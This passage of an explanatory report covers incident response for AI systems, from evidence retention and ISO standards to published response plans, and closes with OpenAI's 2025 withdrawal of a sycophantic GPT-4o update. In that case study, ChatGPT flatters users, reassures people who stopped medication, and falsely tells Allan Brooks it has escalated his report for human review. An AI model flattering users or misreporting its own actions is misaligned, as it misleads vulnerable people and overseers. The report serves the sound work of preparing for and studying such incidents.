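3. Store the file where staff can add records but can't edit or delete them. Engineers should not be able to delete the logs of their own activities.
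4. Keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the file, when, and what they did with it.
5. Save the exact configuration, including the model version and the filter settings.

The fifth step may be impossible if another company hosts the model, because the host may replace or withdraw it. A contract can require the host to keep old versions for an agreed period.

ISO/IEC 27002 warns that people may destroy evidence, on purpose or by accident, before anyone realises how serious an incident is. The company should therefore save the conversation when the teacher's email arrives, without waiting for the assessment.

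### Keeping evidence and keeping little data

A log detailed enough for an investigation contains a lot of private information, such as the girl's conversation about her health. Control 5.33 requires organisations to protect records from loss, while control 8.10 calls for deleting information they no longer need, and control 5.34 requires them to comply with privacy law. A large archive of children's conversations would also attract thieves, so keeping logs to help with one incident could cause a worse one.

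Deleting conversations early also has drawbacks. If the company deletes the logs after 30 days and the girl's parents discover the diet in week six, it can't establish what the chatbot wrote or find other pupils who received similar advice.

Removing names solves only part of the problem, because the remaining text may still identify its author, for example if a pupil mentions her school, swimming club and brother's name. ISO/IEC 27002 distinguishes anonymisation, which permanently breaks the link between a record and a person, from pseudonymisation, which replaces the name with an alias. Anyone with the key can trace an alias back to a person, so the organisation should store the key separately. With anonymised logs, the company could count the dangerous answers but could not warn the people who received them.

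No single retention period serves both aims, but the company can treat different records differently:

- It can keep configuration records for years, because they contain little or no personal data.
- It can store ordinary conversations under aliases for a short, fixed period and then delete them automatically.
- When someone reports a problem, it can immediately exempt the conversation, and others like it, from deletion. If the assessment finds no incident, the normal period applies again.
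- It can require two people to approve looking up the name behind an alias, and log every lookup.
- It can mask names before sending logs to a supplier, as ISO/IEC 27002 recommends.
- It can keep a record of each deletion, so that investigators can tell a routine deletion from a cover-up.

The length of the short period can depend on how late complaints usually arrive. If nine in ten arrive within 60 days, keeping conversations for 60 days preserves the evidence for those nine. Keeping them for a year would hold every pupil's conversations six times as long to preserve evidence for the remaining tenth. For a homework chatbot, the shorter period seems better. A system that helps doctors choose treatments might justify a longer one, because the harm can take months to appear.

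### Harm that breaches none of the three properties

Many harmful outputs breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that reveals another user's address breaches confidentiality, and an agent that deletes a customer's files makes them unavailable. The false sentence about psychedelic mushrooms in Rebecca Green's letter arguably breached integrity, because it made her medical record inaccurate. The error can count as a security incident even though nobody attacked the clinic, because ISO/IEC 27035-1 includes accidents.

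The girl's diet is harder to classify. The company could treat bad advice as a breach of integrity because the information is inaccurate, but harmful text can also be accurate, as with working instructions for making a poison or a trick for hiding weight loss that does deceive parents. Abusive text may contain no factual claim at all.

A better argument for treating a harmful output as a security incident starts from a note to ISO's definition of information security, which says that other properties, such as reliability, can also be involved. ISO/IEC 27002 defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", and a homework chatbot that recommends near-starvation is not behaving as its makers intended. However, the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 27001 requires covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an auditor would have little basis for criticising a company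 that had never considered dangerous advice.

A careful company will add its own controls for harmful content, but a company certified only under ISO/IEC 27001 could ignore the problem and keep its certificate.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI and applies to both providers and deployers. It requires an organisation to assess the possible consequences of AI risks for individuals and societies, as well as for itself (ISO/IEC, 2023). A separate impact assessment must cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Pupils will predictably ask a homework chatbot about things other than homework, so the company would have to consider questions like the girl's before launch.

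ISO/IEC 42001 shares clause 10.2, on corrective action, with ISO 9001. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it requires a statement of applicability and has an annex of controls, Annex A. Annex B gives guidance on those controls under matching numbers, so the guidance for A.8.4 is in B.8.4.

The table shows the provisions that matter most for incidents. Their numbers and titles follow a NIST crosswalk between the final draft of the standard and NIST's own framework for managing AI risks. The crosswalk contains slips, such as two different titles for B.3.2, so anyone who cites a clause in a procedure should check it against the standard.

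| Provision | At the homework company | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | An employee who thinks the chatbot is unsafe for children has somewhere to report it | Who reads the reports, and whether staff can send them anonymously |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Staff check samples of answers and look for changes after each update | How many answers to check, and what result raises an alarm |
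| A.6.2.8 Recording of event logs | The system stores conversations and configurations | What to store, and for how long |
| A.8.3 External reporting | The teacher, the girl and her parents can report harm | How soon someone must read a report |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Schools learn that the chatbot gave dangerous advice | Which incidents to announce, to whom and how fast |
| 10.2 Nonconformity and corrective action | Engineers remove the cause and check that the change worked | Who may declare the problem fixed |

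NIST matches the "External reporting" control with ways of collecting feedback from outside the organisation, not with a duty to inform the authorities. These include processes for users and affected communities to report problems. The control therefore fills the gap left by control 6.8 of ISO/IEC 27001, which covers only reports from staff.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the response itself to the organisation. Its introduction states that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can combine it with other standards and their own experience. The standard does not include "incident" among the 26 terms it defines, and it sets no severity levels or deadlines for containing harm or telling anyone about it. Corrective action still begins with a nonconformity, so the company needs a written requirement that the chatbot not give children diet plans. The company can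 also leave out a control, including A.8.4, if its risk assessment finds the control unnecessary and no outside rule requires it, but it has to justify the omission in its statement of applicability.

This flexibility is reasonable because the standard has to suit both a two-person firm and a bank, and a deadline that is right for dangerous medical advice would be far too strict for a misspelt street name. But two certified companies could therefore treat the teacher's email very differently. If she writes on a Friday evening, one may have an employee on call who can switch off diet answers within 15 minutes, while the other may not open the email until Monday.

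## Published response plans written for AI systems

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify what the homework company should switch off, who may do it or how soon. Several plans written specifically for AI offer answers. Most take their outline from NIST's guide to computer security incidents, and they differ mainly in the kind of harm they were written to address.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is one of the earliest response plans for AI systems, written for companies that develop the most capable models. It is meant for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of its measures also suit smaller harms. In the plan's four stages, the developer prepares, monitors the model in use, restricts it when something goes wrong, and then restores the service and learns from the incident.

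### What a company can restrict

A "deployment correction" is any restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues sort these into five kinds. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the homework chatbot that gave a 14-year-old a dangerous diet.

| Restriction on | What the developer can do | At the homework company |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people or groups, or admit only an approved list | Suspend access for pupils and keep it for teachers |
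| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or connected applications | Allow each pupil 20 messages an hour |
| Features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's memory of a conversation, limit what it may do unsupervised | Block answers that recommend eating less |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing, narrow the model to one task | Confine the chatbot to school subjects |
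| The whole model | Withdraw it, cut the power, delete it, or keep it offline until independent reviewers approve its return | Take the chatbot offline for every school |

The company can combine these measures. A cap on frequency helps when the danger comes from volume, as with mass-produced disinformation, but the girl's conversation was only twelve messages long. A filter and a limit to school subjects would suit her case better and would still let pupils get help with algebra.

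O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer who rolls back to a previous version may have to withdraw that version too if nobody knows whether it has the same fault. They suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown, so that responders can act on weak evidence without cutting off all users.

### A partial restriction with exemptions

One of their invented scenarios shows how a partial restriction might work. Company A lets users send its model many more prompts per hour, which makes it practical to run AI agents without long pauses. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents are collecting trade secrets about computer chips. The company responds as follows.

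1. Its security operations centre, a team that watches for trouble around the clock, picks up the news reports. The manager alerts the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting.
2. The team follows an existing playbook for dangerous new uses of a model and brings back the hourly limit.
3. It exempts customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services and energy companies, if they were already on an approved list.
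4. It emails all customers, and contacts safety-critical ones missing from the list to discuss switching to another system.
5. It informs government agencies and other AI developers.
6. It identifies the people responsible, adds further restrictions and tracking, and lifts the limit several months later.

The exemption keeps an ambulance service running while the company deals with the misuse. The company has to vet customers in advance, because nobody can vet hundreds of them during an emergency. In a second scenario, the company considers exempting its approved customers but decides against it, because attackers could break into their accounts.

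When the fault is in the model itself, exempt customers receive the same bad answers as everyone else. If the homework company also supplied a youth clinic, keeping the clinic's service running would expose its patients to the same diet. Before exempting a customer, the company should ask whether the fault could hurt that customer's users, as well as how much losing the service would hurt them.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree in advance with safety-critical customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also recommend writing exceptions into contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, because a developer that owes compensation for every hour offline may restore a dangerous model too early.

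### Where these restrictions fail

The plan does not cover models whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy that the developer cannot filter or switch off. Stolen weights cause the same problem. The organisation that runs the copy can still restrict it, so a clinic using a public model needs its own filter and off switch.

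A developer that withdraws a model may also owe refunds, and customers whose products stop working may move to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once their models are built into other firms' products. They suggest clear contracts, cooperation between developers and possibly regulation, and say that the problem needs much more work.

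### Who may decide

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, wrote its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) mainly for security teams. The framework has five phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment; eradication (removing the cause) and recovery; and post-incident activities.

The framework also assigns responsibilities. The incident commander is the person in charge of the response.

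| Activity | Has the final say | Does the work | Gives advice | Is kept informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineers | | Lawyers, communications staff |
| Investigate | AI engineers | AI engineers | Incident commander | Lawyers, communications staff |
| Take the model offline | Incident commander | AI engineers | Lawyers | Communications staff |
| Communicate with outsiders | Lawyers | Communications staff | Incident commander | AI engineers |
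| Write the review | Incident commander | AI engineers | Lawyers, communications staff | |

The coalition expects organisations to adapt this table, and they should do so for harmful outputs. Lawyers advise on taking the model offline, so the plan needs to state that the commander can do this without their advice if no lawyer can be reached. Lawyers also have the final say on external communication, which could delay a warning to the girl's school while they consider the company's liability. The homework company should therefore give the commander authority to warn people in danger. It should also add a doctor, because the table includes no one with expertise in eating disorders.

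A plan also has to work when senior people are unavailable. In a third scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts at 1 a.m. to give answers unrelated to users' questions. By 5 a.m., the team on duty concludes that someone or something is interfering with requests, but the chief executive and the security chief are asleep. The team lead consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

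Some companies share this authority widely. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon's customer service staff can withdraw a product from sale after complaints about defects. O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend a particular division of authority for AI. A sensible division would let many people restrict a model but only a few restore it, because an unnecessary restriction interrupts service for some hours, while a premature restart exposes people to the harm again. The coalition's framework similarly requires leadership approval at key stages of recovery.

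Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them, such as when a filter stops dangerous text before a user reads it and nobody can take it back. Other automatic triggers need a check on what they measure. In the night-time scenario, the model shuts down for most customers once users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, but people see only about one bad response in ten, because software handles the rest. If the 3% refers to all responses, about 30% must be bad before the trigger fires. The same trigger would be useless in the diet case, which was a single conversation that a girl who wanted to lose weight might have rated highly.

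### What a playbook contains

A playbook gives step-by-step instructions for one kind of incident. The coalition recommends six parts, which the homework company might fill in like this:

- **Incident type.** The chatbot encourages a pupil to starve, self-harm or hide either from adults.
- **Detection.** Reports come from pupils, parents and schools. Staff also read filter alerts about food and self-harm, and a daily sample of conversations.
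- **Triage and severity.** The person on duty treats the incident as high severity if a child could act on the answer, and phones the doctor.
- **Containment.** Engineers save the conversation and the configuration, block answers about food and weight, and display a helpline number.
- **Eradication and recovery.** The team looks for contributing causes, changes the chatbot, tests it and restores the blocked answers at a few schools first.
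- **Communication.** Staff use a letter to schools and a message to pupils that a doctor and a lawyer approved in advance.

All six of the coalition's sample playbooks and all five of its case studies concern attacks. Its lists of incident types include harmful answers to harmless prompts and biased decisions, but it provides no sample playbook for either.

Following an attack playbook could make matters worse. The coalition's short-term containment measures include blocking users, and its investigation steps include identifying the actor responsible. At the homework company, the user is the person who needs help. Suspending her account would cut her off from the helpline message and might discourage her friends from reporting what the chatbot told them.

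Other parts of the framework apply whether or not anyone attacked the system. Its containment advice depends on how the system is built. Responders can reset a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations or disable an agent's tools. If the system looks up documents before answering, they can quarantine the faulty source, such as the pharmacy's table that listed both strengths of a painkiller. The coalition advises copying the evidence before taking any of these steps, because resetting a memory may destroy the only record of why the system behaved as it did.

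### The NIST guide behind the plans

The phases in these plans come from NIST's Special Publication 800-61. The 2012 edition has four: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. O'Brien and colleagues modelled their four stages on it. The 2025 edition, by Nelson and colleagues, instead arranges the work under six functions from NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework. The coalition's document explains what each might involve for AI:

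- **Govern:** decide who may put a new model into use, and write suppliers' duties into contracts.
- **Identify:** keep an inventory of models, instructions, datasets and connected tools.
- **Protect:** install filters and limit what the system can access.
- **Detect:** monitor prompts and outputs for trouble.
- **Respond:** contain the incident, for example by swapping in a safe earlier version, and tell affected users.
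- **Recover:** restore or retrain the model from a trusted version, and test it before full release.

The first three functions cover work that continues all year, and lessons from each incident feed back into them. This structure is useful to a manager who has to assign and fund that work. An engineer responding to an incident is probably better served by the older list of phases, which follows the order in which she has to act. The coalition uses both, with the six functions as background and the phases as the working procedure.

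### Repair in stages

Microsoft divides repair into three stages (the first hour, the next 24 hours and the lasting fix), which lets a company act before it understands the cause. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* adds that each stage needs an owner, conditions for starting and finishing, and triggers for calling in more senior people.

In the diet example, the first stage would start when the commander declares an incident and end when questions like the girl's bring up the helpline message. Microsoft's readiness test is whether responders can carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of the declaration. The second stage would end once an automated search had found similar conversations and the block covered slang, misspellings and other languages. The third would end when the repaired chatbot passed its tests with the temporary block removed, because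 tests run with the block on show only that the block works.

Temporary blocks tend to stay in place after they are no longer useful, and Microsoft warns that lists of forbidden inputs fail as a permanent solution because people find ways around them. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, has responders consider how long each containment measure will last. Its examples are an emergency workaround that staff remove after four hours and a temporary one they remove after two weeks. When a block has an expiry date, someone has to decide whether to replace or renew it.

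### How long to watch a repair

Microsoft recommends a watch period after every stage, with written criteria for ending it, but does not suggest a length. The company running the chatbot can calculate one from the number of relevant questions the chatbot receives. Suppose pupils ask the repaired chatbot 500 questions a day about food and weight, and the company wants 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 answers, none of them dangerous, which takes six days.

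The figure of 3,000 answers assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous answer. If they recognise only 60%, the company needs 5,000 answers (3,000 ÷ 0.6), which would take ten days to collect. At that recognition rate, 1,000 answers from a quiet weekend would rule out only failure rates above about one in 200. The closing criterion should therefore include a minimum number of relevant answers as well as days, because a watch period during the school holidays could otherwise end with very few answers checked.

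Microsoft recommends rotating the staff who read distressing conversations, scheduling breaks and handovers, and arranging support from colleagues with similar experience. Some teams use visual-spatial activities during breaks to reduce the effect of the material. Managers should discuss these measures with staff before an incident. Microsoft acknowledges that rotation and breaks leave fewer people working at any moment, so a company that plans for ten days of review has to budget for more reviewers than the workload alone would require.

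### Setting severity when context matters more than counts

Security teams can rank a data breach partly by the number of records exposed. For harmful outputs, Microsoft advises also weighing the setting, the people affected, the nature of the content and the potential for misuse.

San José's template turns some of this into a usable scale. The level depends largely on which part of someone's life the system affects.

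| Level | Typical incident | Who manages it | What raises the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor errors with limited harm, and no effect on areas such as civil rights, healthcare, employment or recreation | The AI response team and the system's owner | The system affects one of these areas or becomes increasingly inaccurate |
| Medium | Moderate harm from frequent errors or gaps in human oversight, usually in a non-critical area such as recreation | The AI response team and the chief information officer | The system stops working or affects a critical area |
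| High | Serious harm or near harm, usually with clear evidence that it touches civil rights, healthcare or employment | Also senior executives, department heads, public relations staff and elected officials | |

Under the template, even a minor, easily remedied inconvenience counts as harm, and responders err on the side of finding harm where there is a plausible argument for it. The head of the response team then judges whether the report is serious enough to start a response. This low threshold is practical because most reports will stay at the lowest level, where a small team can deal with them.

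By this scale, the diet is a high-level incident from the first email, and the wrong date for a battle is a low-level one. The scale works less well for the login failure that locked out 40,000 pupils, because it raises a medium incident to high when the system stops working. That rule makes sense for software that dispatches ambulances, but switching off a homework chatbot may protect the pupils.

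San José's levels determine who takes part but not how fast they must act. An organisation could add its own deadlines, such as containment within an hour for high-level incidents, the same day for medium ones and a week for low ones. It may also need to rank incidents within the high level, since "healthcare" covers both a mistyped appointment and a fatal dose. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, doctors faced a similar task.

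A 2026 study of medical AI graded harmful recommendations using the World Health Organization's five classes of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Severe" includes harm that shortens a patient's life or requires a life-saving operation. A hospital could use the same classes to decide which of two high-level incidents its doctors look at first.

Scales designed to compare dangers to whole societies are of little use in a company's response plan. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, sets its top level for physical harm at more than one million deaths. Almost everything a company's response team handles would fall far below that level.

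Agents need a different scale, because the harm lies in what they do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades their actions from 0 to 6:

- 0: no harmful effect
- 1: a control blocked the harmful action
- 2: a reversible action affected only the current user
- 3: an irreversible action affected only the current user
- 4: the effect reached another person, an outside address or a shared system
- 5: the agent gained or granted additional access
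- 6: several completed harmful actions escalated step by step

The scale was built for security testing, but a responder could also apply it to an agent's log after an accident. It measures how far an action reached but not how much anyone lost. An agent that permanently deletes a student's only copy of her thesis scores 3, while one that sends a trivial email to the wrong address scores 4. A response team should therefore record the size of the loss next to the score.

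### How few plans have been tested

The coalition recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, in which staff talk through an invented incident. San José's template requires one at least once a year, and Microsoft wants at least one a year to involve an AI-specific problem, such as a new kind of harm, an unclear cause or a flood of bad outputs. The choice of scenario matters as much as the frequency, because a team that draws every scenario from the coalition's attack cases could rehearse four times a year without ever handling a harmful answer that nobody provoked.

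Talking through an incident also cannot show whether the off switch works, so the coalition recommends timed, hands-on drills in which staff practise containment and recovery. The homework company could send a copy of the teacher's email to its public address at six on a Friday evening and time how long the team takes to block diet answers on a test system. It might find that nobody reads that inbox at weekends, or that the only engineer with the right password is on holiday.

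Preparation for AI incidents seems to be uncommon. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of eleven AI developers and found a dedicated incident response framework in about half. OpenAI and Cohere mentioned response plans but gave no operational detail. Companies may do more internally than they publish. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for exercises and empirical studies to validate playbooks before organisations adopt them widely. The experts consulted for the paper ranked this work third for cost-effectiveness among the security priorities they considered.

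Governments have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found evident weaknesses in emergency response, post-incident review and cross-border exercises. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on data and security, writes that few organisations have updated their playbooks for AI, and that any organisation would find it difficult to have a polished and tested plan this early. He gives no figures. He recommends adding AI to an existing response plan, with the same leaders and the same way of choosing an incident commander, because a separate process would cause confusion when an incident also involves privacy or security.

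That is good advice for an organisation whose existing plan works, but the company has to change the plan's criteria as well as add a chapter. If the plan still defines an incident as damage to the company's own systems, the person on duty may read the teacher's email, see that every server is running, and close the case.

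## OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025

In the last week of April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it made the chatbot flatter users and endorse bad ideas, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. There had been no attack on OpenAI's systems and no outage. Some replies were only silly, such as one saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. But Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT also reassured people who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication.

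OpenAI published two accounts of the incident. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and mostly explains the withdrawal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a full post-incident review. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### From release to rollback

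- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI begins releasing the update.
- **Friday 25 April.** The release is complete.
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April.** Staff watch early usage and feedback while users complain. By Sunday they conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its instructions.
- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
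- **Tuesday 29 April.** Free users have the previous version by morning, and paying users get it later in the day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI publishes its first account.
- **Friday 2 May.** OpenAI publishes its full review.

The faulty version was available to all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users for about two days before OpenAI began to contain it. Most of the delay came from detecting and assessing the problem. Staff reached a conclusion on Sunday and put a first measure in place that night. OpenAI had finished the release on a Friday, so the first complaints arrived over a weekend. A company that releases updates on a Monday has more staff at work when complaints arrive.

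### What the tests measured

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before releasing an update.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users could cause harm, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | High scores |
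| Expert testing | The impressions of experienced staff who spent time talking to the model | Some testers found its behaviour slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of real users | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Anthropic, a competitor, built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

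The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch the problem because of how OpenAI had trained the update. In this stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and will also look better when tested on those ratings, so at least one test has to use a measure that played no part in the training.

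The expert testers were the only check that raised a doubt. OpenAI wrote in its review that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. If that is right, some staff had already identified the problem, and a better test would mainly have given them a measurement to support their case.

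OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it. In its review, OpenAI described this as "the wrong call" but didn't identify who made it. When expert testers object to a launch, the record should name the manager who approved it, as ISO 9001 requires for a concession, and give the reason.

### What users noticed and what they missed

Users had little warning of the change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April mention "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Someone who noticed the flattery could not tell from the notes whether OpenAI had intended it. OpenAI later admitted that it should have announced the update and described the changes more fully.

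Users still complained quickly, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations and many found it ridiculous. User reports are much less effective when users believe the flattery, because someone who believes a chatbot's claim that he is a genius is more likely to press thumbs-up than to complain.

OpenAI had received a warning sign in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but the company's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and was not yet looking for psychological distress. Staff who read messages from users therefore need to treat some enthusiastic messages as possible events and pass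 them on for assessment.

Automated monitoring can find a fault without waiting for complaints, but only if someone has set it up to detect that kind of fault. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags.

### New instructions first, then the old model

OpenAI's first containment measure was to change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This requires no retraining, so it can take effect quickly. The software developer Willison (2025) compared the old and new wording, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed the model to be honest and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

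An OpenAI employee announced that the original prompt had had unintended effects and that the company had found "an antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The Decoder cites the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, who argued that training builds sycophancy into a model's weights and that changing the prompt cannot undo it. A team that trusted the first diagnosis might have stopped after Sunday night's prompt change.

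OpenAI took about 24 hours over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The two measures worked well together because the prompt reduced much of the harm within hours, while the rollback removed the faulty model and did not depend on knowing which part of the training had gone wrong.

### The earlier version had the same fault

OpenAI called the April update HH internally and replaced it with GG, an earlier version released in late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Altman had publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. In both of its accounts, OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced without warning that it had a milder form of the same fault.

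O'Brien and colleagues had warned of this risk in 2023. OpenAI could not easily measure how much better the restored version was because its tests for sycophancy were unfinished. Before restoring an old version of a model, a team should test it with the questions that exposed the fault in the new one. If the old version also fails, the team may still use it, but should keep the corrected prompt in place, tell users about the remaining fault and set a date for replacing the model.

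GPT-4o remained the default until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how much harm any one version did, but they suggest that the danger extended beyond the few days in April when HH was in use.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

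Willison called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good review of a service outage. The second account's main strength is its specific promises, which outsiders can partly check against OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 and the reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
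| Improve tests of the model's behaviour | In October 2025, OpenAI added new sets of test questions, including one on emotional reliance |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions | The release notes record no such case, though a blocked launch might leave no public trace |
| In some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase | The release notes mention none |
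| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI announces many small updates, but only some entries list limitations |

The clearest progress was on testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the model's main improvements. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, quotes sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. Researchers outside the company also found GPT-5 safer. Nina Vasan, whose laboratory at Stanford University helped test the model, told the New York Times that it was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

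Some of OpenAI's later figures are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million users a week. Georgetown Law (2025) objects that OpenAI does not describe in detail how it identified these conversations and has not committed to regular updates. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable, so a future fall in the figure could reflect a change in method.

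OpenAI did not keep its promise to communicate better in January 2026. On 10 January, it reduced the time that one of its models spent reasoning before answering, and by mistake also reduced it for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting. OpenAI disclosed this in its release notes on 4 February, the day it restored the setting, so users who noticed worse answers could find no explanation in the notes for 25 days.

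The pressure that led to the April release returned in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The testers' power to block a launch therefore matters most when a safer model is less popular, though these events do not prove that OpenAI overruled its testers again.

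### Allan Brooks's complaint

Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, tried to report ChatGPT to OpenAI after the rollback. Over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation in May 2025, the chatbot had convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Google's chatbot Gemini helped him see that this was false. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. He had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety.

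Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he doubted this, it said it had manually triggered a review. A few hours later, he asked about the status of the report, and ChatGPT said that several critical flags had been submitted and that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

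None of this was true. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation. The replies were so convincing that Adler asked OpenAI whether it had added such a function, and the company confirmed that it had not. A false confirmation can be worse than no reporting route, because a user who believes a team is already investigating has no reason to contact anyone else.

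Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm, warned that others might be less lucky and offered the full transcripts. After an automated screening message, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and managing its memory. He protested and asked for his report to go to the Trust & Safety or legal team. He then received general advice about chatbot errors and a suggestion to press thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again received no reply that addressed the details.

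Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that many of its support staff are not trained to help users in crisis. But staff do not need to judge these cases themselves. A short rule would be enough: any message that mentions psychological harm, self-harm or danger to others goes the same day to the person who assesses events.

Software could also have flagged the conversation. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed and released classifiers that detect signs of unhealthy chatbot behaviour. After the conversation, Adler ran them on Brooks's transcripts. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. OpenAI has not said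 whether it was using the classifiers at the time of the conversation.

A chatbot should agree with people who are right, so a high rate of agreement is not alarming in itself. The count over a whole conversation is more informative. Suppose the classifier marks 60% of messages in ordinary conversations as agreement. A 200-message conversation would then normally have about 120 marks, and chance alone would rarely push the total above 140. Brooks's rate would produce 170. Real conversations vary more than this calculation assumes, so a company would have to set the threshold from its own data and have a person read the conversations that exceed it.

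*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's response to Adler's findings. The spokesperson said that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its answers to people in distress, with help from mental health experts. The spokesperson also said that the company now directed users to professional help and encouraged breaks in long sessions. The statement does not mention the support team's replies or the classifiers.

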